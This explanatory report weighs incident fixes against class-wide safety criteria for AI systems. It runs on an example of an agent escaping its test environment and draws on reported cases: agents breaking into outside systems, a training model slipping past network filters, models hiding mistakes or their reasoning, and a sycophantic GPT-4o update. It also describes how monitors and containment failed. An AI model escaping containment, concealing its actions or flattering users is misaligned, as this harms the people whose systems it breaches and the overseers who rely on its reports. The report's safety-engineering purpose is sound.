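# Dividing AI safety assurance work between incident fixes and category-level criteria

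## Incident fixes, category-level criteria and the capacity they share

AI safety assurance is the work of gathering evidence and argument that an AI system is acceptably safe, and of removing the reasons to doubt it. The teams that do this work have limited time, and much of their difficulty lies in how to spend it. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. The agent's task is to break into a dummy server inside a closed test environment. The environment still has a connection to a public server from which programs download software packages. The agent finds that connection, gets out through it, and logs in to a machine that belongs to a real company. (Breaches of roughly this kind involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.)

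The team can close the route by blocking the package server, which may take one engineer a day or two. Or it can require every test environment, even those with no history of trouble, to meet a containment standard before any run starts. The standard takes longer because someone has to define containment, write a test for it, apply the test to environments that weren't designed to meet it, and hold back the runs that fail. The block closes a route that certainly works, because an agent has used it. The standard also covers routes that no agent has tried, though only as well as the people who wrote it anticipated them. Most teams will want some of both, and the hard part is deciding how much of each.

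### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set by its developers. The agent in the example crossed such a limit when it left the test environment, so the event was an incident regardless of what the agent then did on the company's machine. If it had reached only a login page and stopped, the event would have been a near miss, an incident that does no harm. Near misses deserve nearly the same attention as harmful incidents because the same route was open in both cases.

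An incident fix is a change that closes the gap one incident exposed. Its usual weakness is that a variant, a new failure that differs from the old one only in detail, can get past it. For example, if the team blocks the package server by its address, the agent can get out again through a copy of the server at another address.

A failure class is a set of possible failures that share a cause, a route or a kind of harm. An incident belongs to several classes at once, and the choice among them affects which other failures a standard covers. The example shares a route with every other escape from a test environment. It may share a cause with cases in which an agent pursues its task past the limits of that task, and it shares a kind of harm with all unauthorised access to other people's computers. A containment standard for test environments covers the class defined by route, but it does not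 cover an agent that a customer runs with ordinary internet access and that breaks into the same machine. Many members of a class will be unseen failures, which have not yet occurred or which nobody has noticed.

A category-level criterion consists of a requirement that covers a whole failure class, a test, and a consequence for failing the test. For containment, the requirement might be that no program inside the environment can open a connection to an address outside a short approved list. The test might be a script that tries direct connections, name lookups, package downloads and shared storage from inside the environment before each run. If any attempt succeeds, the run does not start. A team that writes down only the requirement cannot tell which of its environments comply with it.

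Neither incident fixes nor category-level criteria amount to assurance by themselves. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety assurance in older industries as establishing confidence that risk has fallen far enough. An aircraft engine, in their example, is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that lowered the chance of harm, and its test record is one part of that argument. They think the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed for advanced AI (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) rely too heavily on developers' failure to find problems just before release. A list of closed incidents has a similar weakness, since it covers only the problems that someone found. But Feakins and colleagues are also wary of hard standards, which they consider rigid and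 static, and that criticism would apply to a containment test that nobody revises as agents grow more capable.

### When the work starts and how much it covers

Safety work varies in its trigger, which is whether the team acts before or after something has gone wrong, and in its coverage, which is whether the action deals with a single path to failure or a class of them. All four combinations occur, including broad work after an incident and narrow work before one, as the invented examples in the table illustrate.

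| | Covers one path | Covers a failure class |
|---|---|---|
| Starts after an incident or near miss | Block the package server through which the agent left the test environment | Require every test environment to pass a containment test before any run |
| Starts before any incident | Remove a working cloud password that a reviewer noticed in the settings of one environment | Before agents first get payment tools, require a spending limit that holds across every tool and account, and withhold the tools from any agent that fails the test |

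Removing the stray password is forward-looking work, but it doesn't protect the team against a password in the next environment. The containment standard covers a whole class of problems, even though a breach prompted it. A team that confuses what triggered its work with how much the work covers can misjudge its plans. If it labels all post-incident work "reactive" and all other work "proactive", it can report a healthy balance even when nearly every task in both categories closes only a single path.

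In US medical device regulation, a broad requirement grew out of past failures. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to impose design controls, which are requirements on how a manufacturer designs a device before production begins. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) says Congress acted on findings that faulty design accounted for a significant proportion of device recalls. The agency added the controls to its regulation in 1996. Although recalls happen only after devices reach the market, the resulting requirement applied to devices that nobody had designed yet.

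That breadth had a drawback besides the six years between the Act and the rule. Because the regulation applied to many different devices, the FDA did not prescribe in detail how to design any one of them. Manufacturers had to develop their own procedures to suit the device and the state of the art. A containment standard for AI test environments has the same problem. An approved list of addresses means something different for an environment that needs no network than for one that imitates a whole company's systems, so somebody has to work out what the requirement means in each case.

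### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

Quality managers in manufacturing have long had names for some of these distinctions, taken from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In this vocabulary, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. *Correction, Corrective Action And Preventive Action*, by the training firm Quality Gurus, quotes the 2015 edition, which defines a correction as an "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity" and a corrective action as an "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". A preventive action removes the cause of a "potential nonconformity or other potential undesirable situation", according to the ISO definition reproduced in *Preventive action*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). A note to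 that definition adds that preventive action is meant to prevent occurrence, and corrective action to prevent recurrence.

These words have legal force for medical device makers in the United States. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's regulation has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device quality systems, along with the definitions in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. In May 2026, ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition and changed some definitions. US device law does not adopt such revisions automatically, so the 2015 wording applies until the FDA amends its regulation.

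In the escaped agent example, stopping the run and revoking the access the agent gained to the company's machine is a correction. It ends this breach but leaves the escape route open. Removing the connection to the package server is corrective action. Removing the stray password from an environment where nothing has gone wrong is preventive action.

The ISO distinction between corrective and preventive action does not match the distinction between incident fixes and category-level criteria. The ISO terms depend on whether the nonconformity has already occurred and whether the action reaches its cause, and they leave open how much the action covers. According to notes to both definitions, there can be more than one cause, and the cause a team chooses to address affects how much its action covers. Suppose the package server was reachable because an engineer had copied the settings of an older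 environment that needed it, and nobody noticed because the team does not check environments before a run. The team's corrective action is an incident fix if it treats the open connection as the cause, and the containment standard if it treats the missing check as the cause. A manager who knows only that the team "took corrective action" cannot tell which it did.

The definitions also fit AI awkwardly because a nonconformity presupposes a requirement, and an agent may do something alarming that no written requirement ruled out. *Corrective and Preventive Action Basics* (Tartal, 2014), a set of FDA training slides, records that the 2005 edition of ISO 9000 defined corrective action to include the cause of any "other undesirable situation". The 2015 definition of corrective action omits that phrase, although the definition of preventive action keeps a version of it. The older, wider wording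 is more useful for AI assurance because the requirement is often written only after the event.

The line between "has occurred" and "might occur" is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Tartal repeats an example from the FDA's explanation of its 1996 rule, in which the rejection rate for parts from a moulding process rises from its normal 5 percent to 10 percent. The manufacturer must investigate the process, even though the bad parts were kept out of use. Similarly, an AI team might see blocked connection attempts from its test environments double after a new model arrives. That increase is a good reason to start work, even though nothing has got out. Tartal also lists competitors' similar devices among the sources of data a manufacturer can use. By the same logic, a breach at one AI developer can trigger preventive work at another.

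### Why the two kinds of work compete

The unit of assurance capacity is the engineer-week, one engineer's work for one week. A team of eight has eight engineer-weeks each week, however many incidents arrive. Several features of the work keep this capacity scarce, judging more from how people do the work than from published staff counts.

Few people can do either job well, and they are largely the same people. Explaining how the agent got out requires reading long logs of its actions, understanding the environment's network, and judging whether the model found the route by accident or searched for it. Writing a containment test that a capable agent cannot bypass requires the same knowledge. Hiring relieves the shortage slowly, because new staff learn these systems from colleagues who are already short of time. Good documentation would help, but those colleagues would have to write it.

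The two jobs also begin from different places. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out risk management in five stages:

1. Planning fixes the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identification looks for the sources of risk and the events that could follow.
3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
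4. Evaluation compares the result with the criteria.
5. Mitigation reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

After an incident, much of the identification is already done, because the team knows the route exists and has a record of at least one consequence. People writing a criterion for unseen failures don't have this evidence and must work through all five stages for events that may never happen. In a busy week, the team can easily put the fix first, whether or not it would remove more risk than the criterion.

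Computing capacity and reviewers' time also run short, mostly because of checking. According to Tartal, the US device rules that applied until February 2026 required a manufacturer to verify or validate that each corrective or preventive action was effective and did not harm the finished device. An AI team that takes the same care has to check both kinds of work. After a fix, it has to repeat the failed test several times, because an agent does not act the same way on every run, and confirm that legitimate tasks still work in the altered environment. For a new criterion, it has to run a trial in every environment the criterion covers, and a person has to review each failure to tell a real way out from a fault in the test. The repeat runs may use processors that the developer also wants for training and for its products.

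The work does not run out either. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, both amplifies existing risks and introduces new kinds, and that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. In the running example, a more capable model in the same environment may find a route that its predecessor missed, creating a new incident for the team. The model may also have an ability that no existing criterion covers, such as working alongside other agents for days, which gives the team a new class to consider. Older models that customers still use need attention too. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case has to continue from the start of development until the system is retired.

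Incident fixes and category-level criteria compete for engineers' time, but each can also reduce the work the other requires. An investigation that traces a breach to a missing check supplies much of the material for a criterion, and a containment test that works will spare the team some later investigations. However, the team must find the engineer-weeks for the test this month, before it saves any time on investigations.

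Device makers face a version of the same problem, and the FDA expected them to match the degree of corrective and preventive action to the size of a problem and its risk. Tartal advised manufacturers to rank problems by risk and work down from those with major impact, so that they eventually addressed every area. Ziosi and colleagues likewise count ranking risk-reduction efforts, as a way to allocate resources, among the main uses of risk management. In AI, it is harder to rely on eventually addressing every area. Staff reach the bottom of a list only if they resolve problems faster than new ones arrive, and an assurance team that receives a new model every few months may never get to the lower half. For such a team, the ranking determines which work it does at all, as well as which it does first.

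## How an incident becomes a fix

The table lists the steps a team usually takes between learning that an agent has escaped and declaring the gap closed, with what each step needs and produces. Developers divide the work in different ways, and the order changes in an emergency, when a team will cut off the agent's access before it knows why the agent escaped.

| Step | What it needs | What it yields |
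|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring alerts, reports from staff and users, outsiders' findings | A report of a possible incident |
| Triage | The report and a first look at the records | A severity rating, an owner, and a decision to go on or stop |
| Reconstruction of events | Logs, system settings, records from the agent's tools | A timeline |
| Cause analysis | The timeline, and a way to rerun parts of it | One or more causes that the team could remove |
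| Look-back review | A description of the failure precise enough to search for, and past records | Further cases, or some reason to think there are none |
| The change itself | A chosen cause and the list of known cases | An altered system |
| Regression test | The original failure in a repeatable form | A check to run on every later version |
| Disclosure | The findings so far, complete or not | A report that people outside the team can use |

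### Detection

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the channels through which the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press. Automated monitoring can be very quick, but an alert is of little use unless something then stops the run. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI got round the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

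A monitor of that sort looks for events that someone has already defined, such as a forbidden connection. Bad behaviour in conversation is harder to define, so OpenAI also has AI models search for chats in which the user's mood worsens. OpenAI found that these chats were roughly twice as likely as ordinary chats to violate its Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. This narrows the search, but a flag doesn't confirm a violation. If one in a hundred ordinary chats contained a violation, about 98 in a hundred flagged chats would still contain none.

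Outsiders find incidents as well. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had been writing to. OpenAI already knew about the wiki. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

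### Triage and the volume of incidents

In triage, the team decides whether an event counts as an incident, how severe it is and who should handle it. The label affects how the company responds. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI followed its ordinary playbook for security incidents. It saw the wiki posts as more like a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI did not publish them, and later explained that they did not amount to a security incident.

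On 16 September 2026 the company set out a procedure for such cases in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know, and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

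- **Ready for disclosure.** The case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI reports it publicly within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** The case needs more technical review, and OpenAI reports it within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation.** The case is complex and usually involves third parties. OpenAI has set no fixed timetable for this track, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out.

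According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face breach, which it calls its most severe case, on the larger-investigation track, so the case would have had no deadline. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

These deadlines apply to publication, not to how soon or in what order engineers fix problems. The tracks sort cases by how much investigation remains, so a trivial case and a serious one can share a track if the team understands both well. A developer therefore needs a separate ranking for fixes.

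Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news outlet Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the incidents arose in tests in which the developers were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The count is high partly because developers run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of bad behaviour produces many incidents.

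Suppose 20,000 such incidents reach a team of eight. Ten minutes of triage for each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly ten weeks of the whole team's time, before any repairs began. Investigating every case properly, at two days each, would take the same team 19 years. Real developers can assign more people, but not enough to avoid choosing which incidents to work on. Grouping reports helps, because hundreds may come from one open connection, and a single fix then resolves them all. But there still aren't enough engineers to work on every group at once, and a team that groups too quickly may combine two different causes and fix only one.

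### Reconstruction, causes and the look-back review

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public incident databases seldom hold such records, because developers consider them sensitive. Inside a company, the problem is more often the volume of records. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the slow pace of his company's review in September 2026 to the need to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

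The model itself wrote some of those records. Many agents reason in writing before they act, and this chain of thought can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat a test. But they also cite research in which developers penalised such reasoning and the models learned to hide it. In one of the six cases that OpenAI published with its framework, models in training used their working summaries to conceal mistakes. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account of its actions against records that it could not edit, such as network logs.

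Once the team has a timeline, it can look for causes. Ezell and colleagues sort these into system factors (training, design and standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood or decided). Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes, but they arise from system and contextual factors. In the running example, the agent may have misread the limits of its task, which would be a cognitive error. The open connection to the package server is a contextual factor. Training that rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits would be a system factor, and it would affect every environment in which the model works.

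All of these are hypotheses at first. The team can easily test the contextual one by closing the connection and running the agent again to see whether it looks for another way out. Testing the hypothesis about training may require a new training run, so a hurried team tends to settle for the cause it can check sooner.

In a look-back review, the team then searches past records for the same failure. It counts the matches to learn whether the failure was a one-off or recurring, and sometimes identifies outsiders it has to warn. Anthropic did this kind of review when it searched 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three breaches. A look-back review works only if the developer kept the logs and can describe the failure in terms that a search can match.

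Computer security researchers look beyond past records and search the program itself for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero team, which studies previously unknown software flaws, calls this variant analysis. The researcher looks for the same faulty pattern elsewhere in the code, audits the component that contained it, and works out why the existing automated tests missed it. According to Stone, most researchers find more than one vulnerability at the same time.

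### How widely to draw the fix

The team now has to decide how much the fix should cover. It can close the exact path the incident took, close the variants as well, or remove the cause they share. Project Zero tracks zero-days "in the wild", meaning flaws that attackers were already exploiting when defenders found out about them. Its records show the drawback of closing only the exact path.

One series of attacks on Internet Explorer shows all the possible widths. The browser's garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. It failed to keep track of certain variables in JScript, an old scripting language, so it could free memory that a script was still using, and attackers could exploit the mistake. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, sets out the attack code side by side:

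1. In December 2018 defenders found attackers exploiting one such variable.
2. In September 2019 they found an attack through a different variable, which the attackers reached by way of a function that sorts lists. Microsoft issued a patch, but the original attack code still worked afterwards.
3. In November 2019 Microsoft patched the flaw again, and also closed a variant that used another function in place of the sorting one.
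4. In January 2020 the same flaw turned up once more. The attack code needed only a small change in how it referred to the variable.

Google's analysts attributed all four exploits to the same group. Fixing the exact path would mean blocking the sorting function. Fixing the variants would mean checking every function, and every way of referring to a variable, that leads to the same mistake. Removing the shared cause would have required Microsoft to make the garbage collector track all such variables, or to switch JScript off. Stone calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and comprehensive if the vendor applies it everywhere the flaw occurs.

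To produce the counts, Project Zero wrote a root cause analysis of each zero-day from 2020, covering the flaw and the method of attack (USENIX, *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation*). Stone then compared these flaws with earlier ones.

| Period | Zero-days found in use | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
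| 2022, whole year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The full-year figures are from Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*. Stone found that in several of the cases from early 2022, the vendor had blocked the route used in the sample attack without fixing the root cause. For instance, an iPhone patch checked that a size was below a maximum but did not check for a minimum.

These shares cover only the attacks that defenders caught, so they don't measure the proportion of patches that fail, which could be far lower. Deciding what counts as a variant is partly a matter of judgement, and the two counts use slightly different comparison groups, previously disclosed flaws for 2020 and previously patched flaws for mid-2022. Stone also doubts that attackers exploited one of the six from 2020. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but they do show that attackers search near known flaws and that narrow patches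 leave related flaws for them to find.

An AI agent can behave like such an attacker without malice, because it is persistent. Mills reports that security researchers agree simple fixes would have prevented parts of the Hugging Face episode, and that some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off. Mills also reports that other executives and researchers doubt developers can anticipate every route, because models often get past guardrails using techniques that may never have occurred to a person. Both views may be right. Blocking the package server would have stopped the agent in the running example, but a better agent might have got out through shared storage. The containment standard would cover both routes, so a team that adopts it has turned its fix into a category-level criterion.

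Wide fixes take longer, and users stay exposed while engineers work on them. Stone acknowledges that protecting people quickly can conflict with patching comprehensively. Engineers usually add a narrow block the same day and make the wider change later, provided somebody keeps it on the schedule.

### Changing a trained model

The faults described so far were in code or settings, which an engineer can find and edit. A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so flattery or a habit of looking for passwords can't be traced to a single faulty line. The developer has three main options for correcting such behaviour.

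The developer can roll back to an earlier version. This is quick, and the developer already knows how that version behaves. But rolling back loses every improvement in the new version, and it doesn't help if the earlier version had the same problem.

Retraining changes the model itself, so its effects can extend beyond the behavior being fixed. Ezell and colleagues note that rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Direct edits to a model's internal numbers can lower its scores on unrelated tests. Retraining can also be too narrow, because a model trained against one example may learn only that example. This is a familiar problem with fixes trained on single jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules).

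The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs, or add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. These changes take hours, but the model's tendency remains. A filter misses some attacks and blocks some legitimate work, and a prompt change can affect responses on topics it wasn't meant to address. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt directed it to give a specific response on one political topic.

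### Regression tests and disclosure

A regression test reruns the case that caused the original failure on each new version, to check that the failure has not come back. Microsoft would have caught its faulty patch of September 2019 by running the known attack code against it. The test also has to stay in use after the people who remember the incident have left. In another post, Stone (2022) traces a flaw that engineers fixed completely in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016 while reorganising the code. The flaw remained until January 2022, by which time attackers were using it.

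One clean run is weak evidence that an AI agent behaves well. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from or tamper with its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in adversarial tests where the task had no other solution. At that rate, a team would have a 47 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 50 runs. It would need about 200 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, and those runs would test for only one kind of failure in one environment.

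Disclosure gives the findings to people who can use them, including other developers with the same gap. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Its reports will now cover what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour. OpenAI may publish before it has finished investigating or fixing the problem, although security and legal obligations can delay the details, and legal reporting duties have their own deadlines. Early notice matters most to the people affected. Services Australia, which runs the country's health and social payments, waited 84 days for OpenAI to tell it that agents had breached one of its websites. OpenAI also cautions that its reports describe single instances, so they can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs.

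### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Most of these steps occurred when a fault in training led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

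OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of its tests. Standard evaluations of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good evaluation and trial results and released the update.

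The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a new training signal based on such ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would do well with them in the trial.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid introducing new faults. Neither the prompt change nor the rollback required knowing the cause. But the rollback also removed the rest of the update, which included work on memory and fresher data.

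OpenAI analyzed the cause afterwards, and its conclusions remained tentative. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal holding sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the fuller one to a good outage postmortem, though it is still the company's account of its own mistake.

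OpenAI then widened the fix. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process to guard against a return of the same fault. It also committed to treating behaviour problems in general, including hallucination (confident false statements), deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. The Model Spec had already discouraged sycophancy, but there was no test for it and no consequence if a model showed it. The new commitment added a consequence for a whole class of behaviour, though the tests were less settled. OpenAI said it would block launches based on approximate measures or testers' judgement, even when user trials looked good, but it did not say how strong a tester's doubt would have to be.

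## How a criterion for a whole class of failures is built

A team writing a full criterion must settle in advance the kind of question OpenAI left open after the sycophantic update, such as how strong a tester's doubt must be to block a launch. The team identifies the hazards, draws a boundary around one class of them, states a requirement, chooses the evidence, sets a threshold and attaches a gate, a point that work may pass only if it meets stated criteria. It then checks the criterion against past and invented failures. Teams often go back a step, because an untestable requirement usually means the boundary is in the wrong place.

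### From hazards to a requirement

An incident shows the team one route to harm. To find others, the team can start from the harm and work backwards. In the running example, the harm was that the agent used a computer without its owner's permission. Besides the test environment's network, the agent might have used a password left in its files, an email tool it legitimately had, or a second agent with wider access. The team can add routes found in other developers' incidents and by outside testers who aren't told where to look.

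The list will be longer than anyone can act on. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions for choosing which dangerous abilities to prepare for: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring the risk to be measurable is awkward because it leaves out hazards that nobody can test for yet, however severe. In April 2025, fifteen months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tracked hacking ability but placed "undermining safeguards" among its research categories, for which it was still developing evaluations.

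The boundary should enclose failures that one requirement can prevent and one kind of test can reveal. A workable boundary takes in every training or test run, whatever the task, in which an agent reaches a system that its developer has not approved. Covering only hacking tests, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would miss the model that contacted a public chatbot in September 2026 while in training. Forbidding every agent to contact any outside system would be too broad, because it would stop a customer's agent from booking a flight the customer wants on an airline's website. Engineers would have to grant exceptions every day, and an agent can get out through an exception as easily as through a gap in the controls.

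The team must also decide how to treat blocked attempts. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants developers to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even when something blocks it. That makes sense for judging the model, but an environment that stopped the attempt worked, so the team should record the attempt without failing the environment.

The requirement then states an outcome, in this case that nothing inside the environment can connect to an unapproved address. A requirement that engineers review network settings would be easier to meet, but an engineer can review them carefully and still miss the open package server.

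### Evidence, threshold and gate

The scripted containment test is easy to run and repeat, but it covers only the escape routes its author thought of. An agent told to escape may find others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company using teams of its strongest models to look for such routes. Network records from real runs add evidence of what agents do when nobody has told them to escape.

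Since a single escape fails the environment, the remaining threshold is the number of clean attempts, meaning attempts without an escape. By the formula in the previous section, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts would succeed takes about 3,000 clean attempts, and showing the same for one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These figures may be too low because they assume independent attempts, and copies of one model tend to try the same things.

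The right number also depends on how capable the agent is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds in pairs, one for a measurable sign of risk and one for a measurable sign that the safeguards work. A model that reaches the first may proceed only if the safeguards reach the second. An agent that fails beginners' hacking exercises might need only the scripted test, while one that completes expert exercises might need an environment that has withstood 3,000 attempts by an equally capable model. The paper also calls for safety margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, so the team would apply the stricter test somewhat before the agent reaches expert level.

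The environment has to be checked against the criterion before the run starts, because by the time of release the agent may already have escaped. The check should be repeated whenever the environment's settings change or a more capable model is introduced. Someone other than the engineer waiting for the results should be able to block the run.

### Checking coverage

The table applies the three possible boundaries to two events that have happened and three invented ones. It assumes that the tests work.

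| Case | Hacking tests only | Every training or test run | Every agent and every outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a hacking test through the package server | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model in training contacts a public chatbot (OpenAI, September 2026) | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| An agent leaves a software-writing test through shared storage (invented) | Missed | Covered | Covered |
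| A customer's agent breaks into a company's machine (invented) | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| A customer's agent books a flight (invented, harmless) | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The middle boundary does not cover the customer's agent that breaks into a machine, and the team should record this as a reason for another criterion. Extending the containment standard to cover it would bring back the problem with the flight.

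Replaying an old incident can test a safeguard as well as a boundary. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the engineers who expanded the monitoring already knew about the breach. A harder test would withhold a few past incidents from the people writing the criterion, then check whether the criterion catches them.

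### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models often write their criteria as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for models that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and for a Critical model it must also do so during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

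The threshold depends on what the model can do, so it covers a wide range of unseen failures without anyone having to guess the route an agent will take. But the High gate controls deployment, and the agent in the running example escaped earlier, during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing.

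A threshold also needs a trustworthy measurement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, found that all three policies it compared called for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. A weaker test could let a dangerous model through. By December 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing industry-wide thresholds, with developers showing adequate safeguards before their models passed each one. They suggested basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter a great deal when an agent is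 trying to escape a network.

### How published frameworks score

Capability thresholds usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion and gave supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each score.

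Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get by adopting the best practice among the twelve for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
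| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The companies fell short on most of the steps described above. Most scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, so their frameworks cover mainly the categories they began with, such as biological weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, the category closest to the escaped agent, companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards. Many gates also lacked firm commitments. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, and it was often unclear who could order one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

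Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it committed to in its framework. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The benchmark draws on earlier work by some of the same researchers. The peer ceiling is more persuasive than the raw scores because it is based on commitments that companies had already made. But a company that copied every commitment its peers had made would still fall well short in analysing risk, where some of the methods don't exist yet.

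The vagueness may be partly deliberate. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers some reason to word its commitments vaguely.

### Design rules and the Android record

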